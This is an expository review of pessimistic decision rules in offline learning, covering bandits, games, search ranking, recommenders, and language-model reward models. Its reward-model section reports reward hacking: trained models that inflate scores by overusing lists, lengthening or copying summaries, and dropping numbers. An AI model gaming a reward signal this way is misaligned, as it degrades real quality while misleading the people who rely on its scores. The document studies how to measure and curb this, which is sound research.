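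With two arms, pessimism and optimism were each the best rule in half of the problems. Xiao and colleagues gave one arm 10 observations and the other 5, or 100 and 10, and varied the difference between the arms' true values from −1 to 1. This range guarantees an even split because each problem in which the arm with more observations is better by some amount is matched by one in which it is worse by the same amount, and pessimism's loss in either problem equals optimism's loss in the other.

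Xiao and colleagues spaced the arms' true values evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, with a little random variation, and picked a half or a quarter of the arms at random to be the well-known ones. They then counted how often each rule had the lowest average loss. As the number of arms grew, the share of problems in which pessimism had the lowest loss quickly approached 100%.

Both the random picking and the even spacing favour pessimism. If 50 of 100 arms are well known, the best of those 50 is on average about the second best overall, so a pessimistic chooser can find a very good arm. With 25 well-known arms, it is on average about the fourth best. An optimistic chooser takes a poorly known arm, and loses about 0.2 on average if each of those arms has been observed once.

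Suppose instead that one arm is worth 0.75 and all the others are worth 0.25. The good arm is in the well-known half only 50% of the time, however many arms there are, so pessimism would win only about half of the problems. With 100 arms, its average loss would still be about 0.25, compared with nearly 0.5 for optimism. When the good arm is poorly known, optimism seldom finds it either, so its average advantage on those problems is small. The share of problems a rule wins can therefore be a poor guide to its average loss.

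If a company had plenty of data only on its worst products, optimism would win most of the time instead. The simulations measure losses exactly, but we can use the shares of wins to predict how a rule will do on a company's own problems only if the company's data arose in a similar way.

### A gridworld and simple video games

In 2020, Buckman and colleagues tested pessimism on problems with many steps. They compared four methods: copying the past behaviour in the data, using the greedy method, penalising uncertainty, and penalising departures from past behaviour.

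The first environment was a grid of 64 squares with four possible moves from each. A move went in a random direction 20% of the time, and the chance of a reward depended on the square and the move. In one experiment, the data consisted of 2,000 moves, which is only about eight for each combination of square and move even if the data cover them evenly. The policy that produced the data ranged from completely random to optimal. In the other experiment, the policy took a random move half the time, and the amount of data ranged from one move to 200,000.

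The program gave a random reward between 0 and 1 to any move that did not appear in the data. The greedy method will therefore choose some moves only because their random reward was high. This is why it did badly when the data came from a nearly optimal policy, which rarely tries anything but the best moves, and better when the data were more random.

The results broadly matched Buckman and colleagues' predictions. Penalising uncertainty worked best, and the resulting policy approached the optimal one as the data grew. Penalising departures from past behaviour worked somewhat better than copying that behaviour, but did not produce a policy that approached the optimal one.

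They then used four games from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, with 500,000 recorded moves in each dataset. They tested only the penalty for departing from past behaviour, because they had no good way to measure a neural network's uncertainty. Copying did well when the data came from a nearly optimal policy, and the greedy method did well when the data were random. The pessimistic method did about as well as copying on nearly optimal data and better than copying on more varied data.

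Freeway was the exception. When the data mixed good and random moves, the greedy method was nearly optimal, but the pessimistic method barely improved on copying. The penalty kept the program close to the old policy, as in the example of the website that never switches to article B.

In both environments, the researchers could run the chosen policy and measure its true value. The grid results are averages over 1,000 trials, but the game results are averages over only three, so small differences between methods in the games may be due to chance. The game experiments also provide little evidence about penalties based on uncertainty.

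### Ranking search results

Cief and colleagues applied pessimism to lists of search results. Twenty pages can fill four positions in 116,280 ways, and most of these lists will never appear in the data.

They avoid computing a separate bound for each list by using a *click model*, a simple description of how people read search results. In the *cascade model*, a visitor reads from the top and clicks the first attractive result. If θ is the chance that a result attracts a click from someone who reads it, the chance that a visitor clicks anything in the list is

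1 − (1 − θ₁)(1 − θ₂)(1 − θ₃)(1 − θ₄)

This rises with each θ, so putting a lower bound for each result into the formula gives a lower bound for the list. Twenty bounds therefore cover all 116,280 lists. For example, if two results have lower bounds of 0.3 and 0.2, a list of those two has a lower bound of 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44.

Cief and colleagues compute the bound for each result either from Hoeffding's inequality or from a Bayesian posterior. In the Bayesian version, the lower bound is a low percentile of the posterior for θ. Suppose one result has appeared once and got a click, while another has appeared 1,000 times and got 500 clicks. If every value of θ was equally likely beforehand, the tenth percentiles are 0.32 and 0.48, so the pessimistic chooser picks the second result. The greedy chooser picks the first because it compares the maximum likelihood estimates, which here are the observed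 click rates of 1 and 0.5.

One set of experiments tested the pessimistic method on search logs from Yandex, a Russian search engine. Click models were fitted to the logs and used to generate new clicks, so the best list under each model was known. On the ten most frequent queries, the pessimistic method had a smaller loss than maximum likelihood for almost every penalty size and under all three click models. Estimating the prior from the data, as in empirical Bayes, improved the results further. These experiments kept only the top four positions of each list, and the gains were smaller without that restriction.

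The gain also depended on the amount of data. When the penalty setting was fixed and the number of logged lists per query ranged from 50 to 500,000, the gain was largest at 100,000. Cief and colleagues explain that penalties don't help much with few lists because all the estimates are too uncertain, and that with very many lists the estimates are no longer uncertain enough to need a penalty.

The clicks came from a model, so the researchers also tested what happens when the chooser assumes the wrong model. In one test, the pessimistic method's loss was half that of maximum likelihood, but other methods better suited to the true model beat both. In the reverse test, the pessimistic method beat all the alternatives.

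Three further datasets contained no clicks, only people's ratings of how relevant each page was to a query. Cief and colleagues turned the ratings into click probabilities, from 0.05 for an irrelevant page to 0.8 for a highly relevant one, and again found that pessimism did better for most penalty sizes. In these simulations, relevant pages were more likely to appear in the logged lists, which is realistic but also favours pessimism.

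These experiments use real queries and pages, which makes them more realistic than a bandit with evenly spaced arms. But the visitors are simulated, so the size of the gain depends on how well the click models describe real visitors.

### Recommending single items

Cief and colleagues built on *Pessimistic decision-making for recommender systems* (Jeunen and Goethals, 2022), which covers recommending one item at a time. Jeunen and Goethals predict clicks with ridge regression, a standard method that pulls a model's weights towards zero. They score each item by its average predicted value minus a penalty of α standard deviations. The penalty takes little compute because ridge regression has a Bayesian interpretation that gives a formula for the average and standard deviation of each prediction.

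In the simplest case, the model learns about each item separately. If an item has had c clicks in n showings, its estimated click rate has mean c/(n + λ) and standard deviation σ/√(n + λ), where λ sets how strongly the estimate is shrunk towards zero and σ is the noise in a single showing. Take λ = 1 and σ = 0.3. An item clicked on its only showing has a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.21, while an item with 100 clicks in 1,000 showings has a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The lower bound is the mean minus α standard deviations. With α = 1, the first item has the higher bound, 0.29 against 0.09. With α = 2.5, the second does, 0.08 against −0.03. A weak penalty can therefore leave the greedy choice in place even when it is based on a single click.

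Jeunen and Goethals found that pessimism significantly improved performance across a wide range of simulated environments. It helped most when the old system had made few random recommendations, when there were few records and when there were many items to choose from. The theory predicts this, because all three conditions leave some items with very little data.

The social media company ShareChat later tested this approach with real users. These platforms rank posts by a weighted sum of signals such as clicks, shares and viewing time. In *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning*, Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues (2024) choose the weights by maximising a lower bound on the platform's overall goal. They found that ordinary bounds based on the bell curve were too high too often, so they added a correction that depends on the policy. They report that the method worked in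 simulations, tests on logged data and live experiments, and the company deployed it.

A live experiment measures what real users do, so it doesn't depend on a click model. But to learn how much of an improvement comes from pessimism, a company would have to compare the new system with an otherwise identical one that has no penalty.

### Trading expected gain against evidence of a gain

A hospital or company that adopts a new policy often wants statistical evidence that it is better than the old one. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) proposes a way to search for policies that are likely to pass a significance test. It considers two goals, the expected gain over the old policy and the expected *z-score*, which is the gain divided by its standard error. Passing a test at 95% confidence requires a z-score of about 1.96.

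The two goals can conflict. Suppose an experiment randomly sends each of 1,000 people either a new or an old text message. For half of them, the new message raises the chance of vaccination from 20% to 30%, and for the other half from 25% to 25.2%. Compared with random assignment, sending everyone the new message raises the average vaccination rate by 2.55 percentage points. Sending it to everyone in the first half, while still assigning messages at random in the second, raises the rate by 2.5 points.

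| Who always gets the new message | Expected gain | Standard error | Expected z-score | Chance of passing the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.55 points | 1.58 points | 1.62 | 37% |
| First half only | 2.50 points | 1.11 points | 2.25 | 61% |

Giving up a fiftieth of the gain greatly improves the chance of demonstrating it. Changing the policy for the second half adds almost nothing to the gain but makes the estimate a lot noisier. When a policy leaves someone's assignment probabilities unchanged, that person's outcome doesn't affect the comparison.

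Mixing the new policy with the old one in the same proportion for everybody doesn't improve the z-score, because it reduces the gain and the standard error by the same factor. The z-score improves only if the policy changes more for some people than for others. Bastani and colleagues calculate the range of best compromises, from the policy with the highest expected z-score to the one with the highest expected gain. Most of these policies involve some randomness.

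This approach is closely related to maximising a lower bound. If the lower bound on the gain is the gain minus c standard errors, we can write it as

gain × (1 − c/z)

If the highest lower bound is positive, the policy that achieves it is one of Bastani and colleagues' compromises, because a positive lower bound rises with both the gain and the z-score.

One test of the method used data from an experiment in which about 680,000 customers of an American pharmacy received one of 22 text messages about flu vaccination, or none. A model was trained on about 475,000 of these people, and the resulting policies were tested on 203,000 by inverse probability weighting. The greedy policy sends each person the message with the highest predicted effect. The model predicted that this would raise the vaccination rate by 20%, but the test showed an increase of only 3.5%, which was not statistically significant.

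| Policy | Estimated increase | Significant at | People with no randomness in their assignment | Overlap with the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 3.5% | – | 100% | 4.5% |
| First compromise | about 3.5% | 95% | 47% | 7.4% |
| Second compromise | about half as much | 99% | 0% | 36.1% |

The test of the greedy policy was weak because, with 23 options, only about 9,000 of the 203,000 people had received the message that the policy would have sent them. Since 25.6% of people got vaccinated, a relative increase of 3.5% is about 0.9 percentage points, and the standard error of the estimate is about 0.5 points.

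The first compromise had about the same estimated effect as the greedy policy, so the experiment shows that a policy with a similar estimated effect can be easier to verify, but not that it is better for patients. The model's predictions for the compromises were also far too optimistic, so the method limits the harm from the optimizer's curse but doesn't remove the curse from the predictions.

The 95% confidence level may also be somewhat overstated. Bastani and colleagues describe the two compromises by their test results, which suggests that they picked them after seeing those results. If so, the optimizer's curse applies here too. The policies are similar to one another, so the overstatement may be small, but a hospital should choose its policy before looking at the test data.

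### Choosing the strength of the penalty

Few of these studies used penalties as large as the theory requires. Cief and colleagues call the theoretical intervals too conservative and treat the failure probability δ as a setting to tune. Buckman and colleagues' guarantee for staying close to past behaviour multiplies the penalty by 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the weight on each future step relative to the one before. They used γ = 0.99 for the grid, which makes this factor 10,000. They left the factor out and set the strength of the remaining penalty to 1 after a simple manual search.

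A chooser with fixed data couldn't carry out such a search. For the games, Buckman and colleagues limited this advantage by tuning only on Breakout, with one nearly optimal dataset and one random one. They then used the same strength of 0.25 everywhere. The disappointing result on Freeway may therefore be typical when someone applies a penalty that worked on one problem to a different one.

Deciding when to stop training is also a form of tuning. In the games, performance rose and fell sharply during training, and some methods did well early and then collapsed. A researcher who stops at the best moment is using information about true performance. Buckman and colleagues recommend fixing the length of training in advance, to avoid accidentally choosing a moment when performance happened to be high.

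Recommender systems have the same difficulty. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* (2023) points out that Jeunen and Goethals' method requires a value for α, and that the best value may be hard to find.

Cief and colleagues chose δ more realistically, using simulated clicks based on the first five days of the Yandex logs. This gave δ = 0.2, which they kept fixed for the remaining 23 days. A search engine could do the same with its own records, although it would be tuning the penalty to a click model instead of to real visitors. With δ = 0.2, each Bayesian bound has a 10% chance of being too high if the prior is right. Among 20 pages, two bounds would be too high on average, so these are not valid lower bounds for all the lists at once. The method did improve on maximum likelihood in the simulation, but the guarantee from the earlier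 sections doesn't cover that improvement.

Bastani and colleagues let the user set the strength of the pessimism by choosing a target gain and z-score. A parameter ζ limits how much each addition to the expected gain may add to the squared standard error. For an expected gain of λ, the squared standard error is at most ζλ/2, so the expected z-score is at least √(2λ/ζ). Someone who hopes for a gain of one percentage point and wants an expected z-score of at least 1.96 would therefore set ζ to 2 × 0.01 / 1.96², or about 0.005.

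An expected z-score of 1.96 gives a 50% chance of passing the test, because the observed score is equally likely to be above or below 1.96. For an 80% chance, the expected score must be about 2.80, which requires halving ζ. These calculations use the model's predictions, so the real chance will be lower if the model is too optimistic, as it was for the text messages.

A lower bound can also guide the choice of penalty strength. *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning* (Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues, 2024) derives bounds on a policy's worst-case performance that can be calculated entirely from logged data. A company could train ten policies with different penalties on one part of its records, calculate a bound for each on the rest, and keep the policy with the best bound. The bounds must hold for all ten policies at once, which would raise a Hoeffding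 penalty at 95% confidence by only 27%.

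## Experiments with language-model reward models and self-improvement loops

Companies that train language models can't ask people to grade every answer, so they train a reward model to score them. The training data are pairs of answers to the same question, with a label showing which one a person preferred. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)), so an answer that scores one point higher has a 73% predicted chance of being preferred. The score is an estimate in the sense of the earlier sections, and the true objective is what people would think of the answer.

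Best-of-N sampling uses the scores to pick among finished answers, while reinforcement learning uses them to train the language model to give high-scoring answers more often. Trainers usually maximise the average score minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the new model's behaviour departs from the original model's.

Either method can raise the score while quality falls, which researchers call reward hacking or overoptimisation. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows how the KL penalty controls this. In the ideal trained model, each answer's probability is its original probability times exp(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1, where β is the weight of the penalty. If an answer's score is too high by e, its probability gets an extra factor of exp(e/β) before rescaling.

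Suppose the original model gives a certain bad answer one time in 10,000, and that answer's score is one point higher than every other answer's. The trained model gives this answer about three times in 10,000 with β = 1, but 69% of the time with β = 0.1. The preference data probably contain no answers of this kind, so training on them would not have corrected the score.

### Ensembles of reward models

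In 2023 two groups tested whether several reward models are harder to exploit than one. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement, so that they could measure true quality without paying human raters. They trained five much smaller reward models on the same set of its preferences, each with a different random seed. In some experiments they also flipped 25% of the labels, because human raters disagree roughly that often.

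They compared three ways of combining the scores r₁, …, r_k of one answer:

- the mean of the scores
- the lowest score
- the mean − w × the variance of the scores

The lowest score is too high only if every model scores the answer too high. The variance penalty lowers the score when the models give different scores.

With best-of-N sampling and up to 12,500 answers per question, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models improved final quality by about 30% over a single model, and by about 75% when some training labels were flipped. Neither of the two pessimistic rules for combining the ensemble's scores led to overoptimisation, but averaging the scores did when labels were flipped.

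Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The pessimistic rules reduced it, but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty (β = 0.01). A single reward model needed β = 0.2, which greatly reduced quality.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less hopeful conclusion using preferences from real people. They trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, starting from five pretraining runs. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time on two of the three tasks.

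Ensembles from different pretraining runs worked best. On a Reddit summarisation task, best-of-N with the largest reward models beat the original language model 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble from one pretraining run, and 90% with an ensemble from five runs. These ensembles used the plain mean, which was usually the best method or close to it. Taking the minimum was worse overall, and subtracting the standard deviation helped only slightly, and only on the summarisation task with smaller models. Much of the benefit here therefore came from averaging, which makes the estimate more accurate, rather than from pessimism.

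Some errors survived in every ensemble. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a language model to be helpful, roughly 50% of its answers contained lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original post. Models trained for factual accuracy wrote short summaries and left out numbers, since a summary with few claims contains few errors. All the reward models gave these habits high scores, so there was little disagreement to penalise, as the theory of shared errors predicts.

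Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging n reward models makes the trained model's true reward approach the ideal at a rate of 1/√n. Their proof assumes that the reward models' errors average to zero across training runs. A bias that appears in every run, for example towards lists, violates this assumption, and they leave such systematic errors to future work.

### One formula for the ensemble penalties

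*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty from one expression.

They give each answer a probability distribution p for its reward r. An imaginary opponent may replace p with a worse distribution Q, but pays β times the KL divergence of Q from p. The answer's pessimistic score is the lowest total that the opponent can reach:

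min over Q of { average of r under Q + β × KL(Q, p) } = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

Here E is the average under p. To see why the two sides are equal, let Q* be the distribution we get by multiplying p by exp(−r/β) and rescaling. The expression in braces then equals β × KL(Q, Q*) − β log E[exp(−r/β)]. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero when the two distributions match, so the opponent does best by choosing Q*.

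If r is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², then E[exp(−r/β)] = exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and the score becomes

μ − σ²/(2β)

This is the variance penalty with w = 1/(2β). When β is very large, any change the opponent makes is penalised too heavily to be worthwhile, so the score is the mean. As β approaches zero, the opponent can make changes without penalty, and the score approaches the lowest value that p allows.

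For distributions that aren't normal, the variance penalty is only an approximation. Suppose eight reward models give an answer a score of 1 and two give it 0:

| β | −β log E[exp(−r/β)] | Mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | −7.20 |

At β = 0.01 the approximation is far below the lowest score any model gave. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it for small ensembles, because five scores are too few to estimate the finer shape of a distribution. Even the variance estimated from five scores is typically off by about 71%.

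By Markov's inequality, there is at most a δ chance that an answer's reward is more than β ln(1/δ) below the pessimistic score the formula gives it. With K answers, subtracting β ln(K/δ) from every score gives lower bounds that all hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The amount subtracted is the same for every answer, so it doesn't change which one is chosen. But the bounds are guaranteed only if p is right, and p can't be right if it comes from five reward models that all overrate lists.

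Hahami and colleagues also suggest using the same β for the opponent as for the KL penalty in training, which would set the size of the variance penalty without tuning. They acknowledge that the two coefficients play different roles and needn't be equal, and they did not test the suggestion experimentally. A β of 0.01, which worked well for Coste and colleagues, would give w = 50, but one of their reinforcement-learning experiments used w = 0.1.

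### Penalising unfamiliar answers

If all the reward models make the same mistake on unusual answers, a penalty could depend on how unusual an answer is instead of on how much their scores differ. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared answers using their reward model's internal representations. Across four language models and 15 datasets, reward-hacked answers lay far from the answers that the language model gave before reinforcement learning. They penalise this distance during training and present the penalty as equivalent to pessimism. This makes sense because in a linear model the standard error of a prediction grows with the same kind of distance.

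In *From Curiosity to Caution*, from April 2026, Yu and colleagues measure unfamiliarity by prediction error. They freeze a reward model and train a smaller network to predict the numbers that one of its layers computes for an answer. The training examples are ordinary answers from the language model itself to the maths problems in GSM8K. Nobody needs to label them. The small network learns to predict well for answers of this kind, and its error should be larger for unusual ones. Each answer's final score is

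reward score − w × (prediction error)²

after rescaling both parts to have the same spread. Yu and colleagues call the method "caution" because it reverses "curiosity", a technique that rewards a program for reaching situations that it predicts badly.

They tested it with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open language model, drawing up to N = 512 answers per question. They trained the small network only on GSM8K, but the test questions also came from MATH-500, a set of harder maths problems, and BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at N = 512, with the highest percentage at any N in brackets.

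| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 (79.3) | 80.3 (81.3) | 81.1 (82.6) |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 (11.5) | 11.9 (13.6) | 10.1 (12.3) |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7 (17.3) | 22.1 (22.9) | 11.0 (18.5) |

Adding the penalty to the reward score raised accuracy at N = 512 on all three benchmarks. On GSM8K, it also beat the best result the reward model reached without the penalty at any N, so the gain there was not only due to a badly chosen N.

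The gains should be compared with the column for the penalty alone, where the method picks the most typical answer without using a reward score. This did almost as well as the combination on GSM8K and better on the other two benchmarks. On BigBench-Hard, the reward model made selection worse at N = 512, so part of the rise from 1.7% to 11.0% comes from giving it less weight. The penalty alone was twice as accurate as the combination there.

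Typical answers may also do well because they follow the required format. In one example, the answer with the highest reward among 1,000 answers was long and wrong, and it lacked the final line that the instructions required. The penalty moved it to 996th place. On another question, the penalty raised a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th place to first.

In further tests on GSM8K, Yu and colleagues varied the penalty's share of the combined score. Accuracy at N = 512 was 80% to 81% for shares of 0.6 and 0.8, but only 72.5% for a share of 0.2. When they trained the small network to predict a random network's output instead of the reward model's, no share gave an accuracy above 74.9%.

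A larger predictor made smaller errors on the training task but selected slightly worse answers, probably because it also predicted unusual answers well. A user therefore can't judge how well the penalty works by how well the predictor fits the training task.

Yu and colleagues also don't show that the penalty gives a valid lower bound on real data. The squared prediction error has no guaranteed relationship to the size of the reward model's mistake, since an unusual answer may be excellent and a typical one may be wrong. The limit of 2b(x*) therefore doesn't apply.

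They prove a theorem for a simplified case. Each answer is a list of normally distributed random features, and the true reward is a weighted sum of some of them. The reward model weights these features correctly but also gives weight to irrelevant ones. Under further conditions, the penalty steers the choice away from answers with extreme irrelevant features, and the ratio of the chosen answer's true reward to the best answer's approaches 1 as N grows.

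If the relevant and irrelevant features are independent and add equally to the variation in scores, best-of-N without a penalty gets 1/√2, or about 71%, of the best possible improvement. That improvement still grows with N, so this version of the model explains why best-of-N may gain too little, but not why its accuracy fell in the experiments.

### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

Instead of subtracting a penalty afterwards, we can build pessimism into the reward model. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start from an ordinary reward model and adjust it to make the following sum as small as possible:

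(average score of best-of-n answers − average score of reference answers) + c × error in predicting the human preferences

In each round, the method draws several answers to a question, finds the one with the highest score, and lowers that score relative to a reference answer's score. The last term in the objective counteracts this when a lower score would contradict the preference data. Training therefore reduces high scores that the data don't support but preserves well-supported ones. This resembles the use of confidence sets for linear models, where a policy's lower bound is its lowest value under any model that fits the data.

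Xu and colleagues prove that best-of-n with the resulting reward model does nearly as well as best-of-n with any other reward model whose choices the data cover. The bound on the difference shrinks like 1/√N, where N is now the number of human comparisons. The proof assumes the model can represent the true reward. If scores lie between −R and R, the bound also contains the factor (1 + exp(R))², which is about 14 for R = 1 and 22,000 for R = 5.

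They tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, using language and reward models with a billion parameters. Another language model judged whether each summary was better than one written by a person. After reinforcement learning, the trained models won this comparison at the following rates:

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

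Xu and colleagues claim that a pessimistic reward model needs no separate regularisation, and the right-hand column supports this for the task they tested. Without a KL penalty, training against the ordinary reward model produced very poor summaries, while training against the pessimistic one produced the best in the table. Adding a KL penalty when training against the pessimistic model made the summaries worse.

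The improvement over the standard method is much smaller, from 40.2% to 40.8%. But in direct comparisons with six other methods, the new method won 50.1% to 72.0% of the time. On a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, it scored 98.3%, compared with 95.0% for the best alternative.

The theorem doesn't explain the reinforcement-learning results. Xu and colleagues trained the reward model against best-of-64, whose KL divergence from the original model is at most ln 64 − 63/64, or about 3.2. The language model trained without a KL penalty reached a divergence of 114, far outside the region where the method had searched for overrated answers. It still wrote good summaries, but with a different task or a larger model, training might exploit errors that best-of-64 never found.

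### Models that rewrite their own instructions

The optimizer's curse also affects systems that propose changes to themselves and keep those that score well. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied language models that rewrite their own instructions for a task, such as sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories.

In each generation, the model receives its current instruction and four of its mistakes, and writes four new versions of the instruction. The loop scores every version on the same n test items. Under the greedy rule, the highest-scoring new version replaces the current instruction if it scores higher. Hu and Tang measured true accuracy on 600 other items.

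After the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, most later rewrites made it worse. Depending on the model and task, only 4% to 39% improved on the current instruction. In a pilot study with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on TREC, a task of sorting questions by type, later rewrites lowered accuracy by an estimated 9.4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 7.1.

With 16 test items, the error in a measured change might typically be about 8 points. If the errors are independent, the best of four rewrites then looks about 6 points better than it is. The shrinkage factor from the Bayesian section is 45%, so less than half of that rewrite's measured lead over the average rewrite is real. With 256 items, the typical error falls to 2 points and the overstatement to about half a point.

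Reusing the items over many generations makes the overstatement larger. Hu and Tang fixed their main tests in advance and ran eight greedy loops for each of four combinations of model and task. With 16 items, the final score on the test items exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points on average. With 256 items, the excess was 1 to 5 points. On the bank messages, the reported gain for loops with 16 items was 12.5 points, while true accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

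More items also led to better instructions on TREC, where the true gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for a larger one. On GSM8K, more items made no clear difference.

Hu and Tang then compared the greedy rule with stricter ones. A Bayesian rule used the pilot studies as its prior and accepted a rewrite only if its expected true effect was positive. If true effects have mean m and standard deviation s, and independent errors have standard deviation e, this requires a measured gain of more than −m × e²/s², or about 12 points in the example with 16 items. A confirmation rule picked a winner on half of the items and required it to win again on the other half. The table shows the final true accuracy with each rule minus that with the greedy rule, in points, using 16 items:

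| Model and task | Bayesian rule | Confirmation rule |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, TREC | −1.3 | +2.1 |
| Larger model, TREC | −2.5 | −6.4 |
| Smaller model, bank messages | +1.1 | −1.7 |
| Smaller model, GSM8K | −5.7 | −0.4 |
| Average | −2.1 ± 1.1 | −1.6 ± 1.2 |

Neither rule beat greedy acceptance overall. The averages are compatible with no difference, but the experiment would probably have detected a 3.2-point improvement from the Bayesian rule.

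A standard significance test at the 5% level did much worse on TREC, ending 7.4 points below greedy for the smaller model and 12.3 for the larger one. The test accepts a rewrite only if the lower bound on its gain is positive. With 16 items, the rewrite must correct at least five more answers than it spoils, a measured gain of 31 points. The test blocked most of the useful rewrites as well as most of the harmful ones.

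### One decision and a sequence of decisions

On fresh test items, the calibrated rules did improve single decisions, so why didn't they improve whole runs?

The stricter rules hardly affect which rewrite ranks first, because all four rewrites are scored on the same items and so have about equal penalties. The rules mainly affect whether any rewrite replaces the current instruction.

Greedy acceptance also becomes stricter when the loop reuses its items, even without a threshold. The error in a measured gain is the rewrite's error minus the current instruction's error. The current instruction was accepted partly because luck raised its score on these same items, so each new rewrite has to beat an inflated score. Late in the greedy runs with 16 items, that score was 13.6 points too high. A rewrite that was truly 10 points better, with no luck of its own, would score about 4 points lower and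 be rejected. Adding a threshold may reject even more good rewrites.

Hu and Tang call this possible effect "lock-in". When a rewrite replaced an instruction that had also won on the same 16 items, its gain was overstated by 5.2 points on average, compared with 9.7 predicted for fresh items. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because later rewrites may share some of the current instruction's luck. In one small experiment, drawing new items in every generation didn't raise the final gain.

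The Bayesian rule also considers only the expected improvement in one generation, although the accepted instruction is the starting point for all later rewrites. Rejecting a good early rewrite can therefore lose more than its immediate gain. This matters most when good rewrites are rare. In loops with a newer model, the first generation produced at least 90% of the final gain.

The guarantees behind the stricter rules also fail, because the loop picks the best of four rewrites before testing and then reuses the same items in the next generation. A bound that allowed for every instruction the loop might write would be valid, but with 16 items it would reject nearly every rewrite.

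Using more validation items avoids some of these problems but leaves less compute for the search. Hu and Tang also studied GEPA, a program that evolves instructions and keeps the one with the best validation score. With 16 validation items, the reported gain on TREC was 38.8 points, but the true gain was 19.2. With 256 items, the reported gain was within 3 points of the true one. But on a fixed budget of 2,250 evaluations, GEPA tried 91 instructions with 16 items and only 9 with 256, and the true gains were about the same, at 18.5 and 19.0 points.

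A separate test set can at least correct the reported gain. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the current one on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of what a loop with 16 items uses to score its rewrites. It removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That error is still too large to confirm a gain of a few points, which would take a few hundred items.
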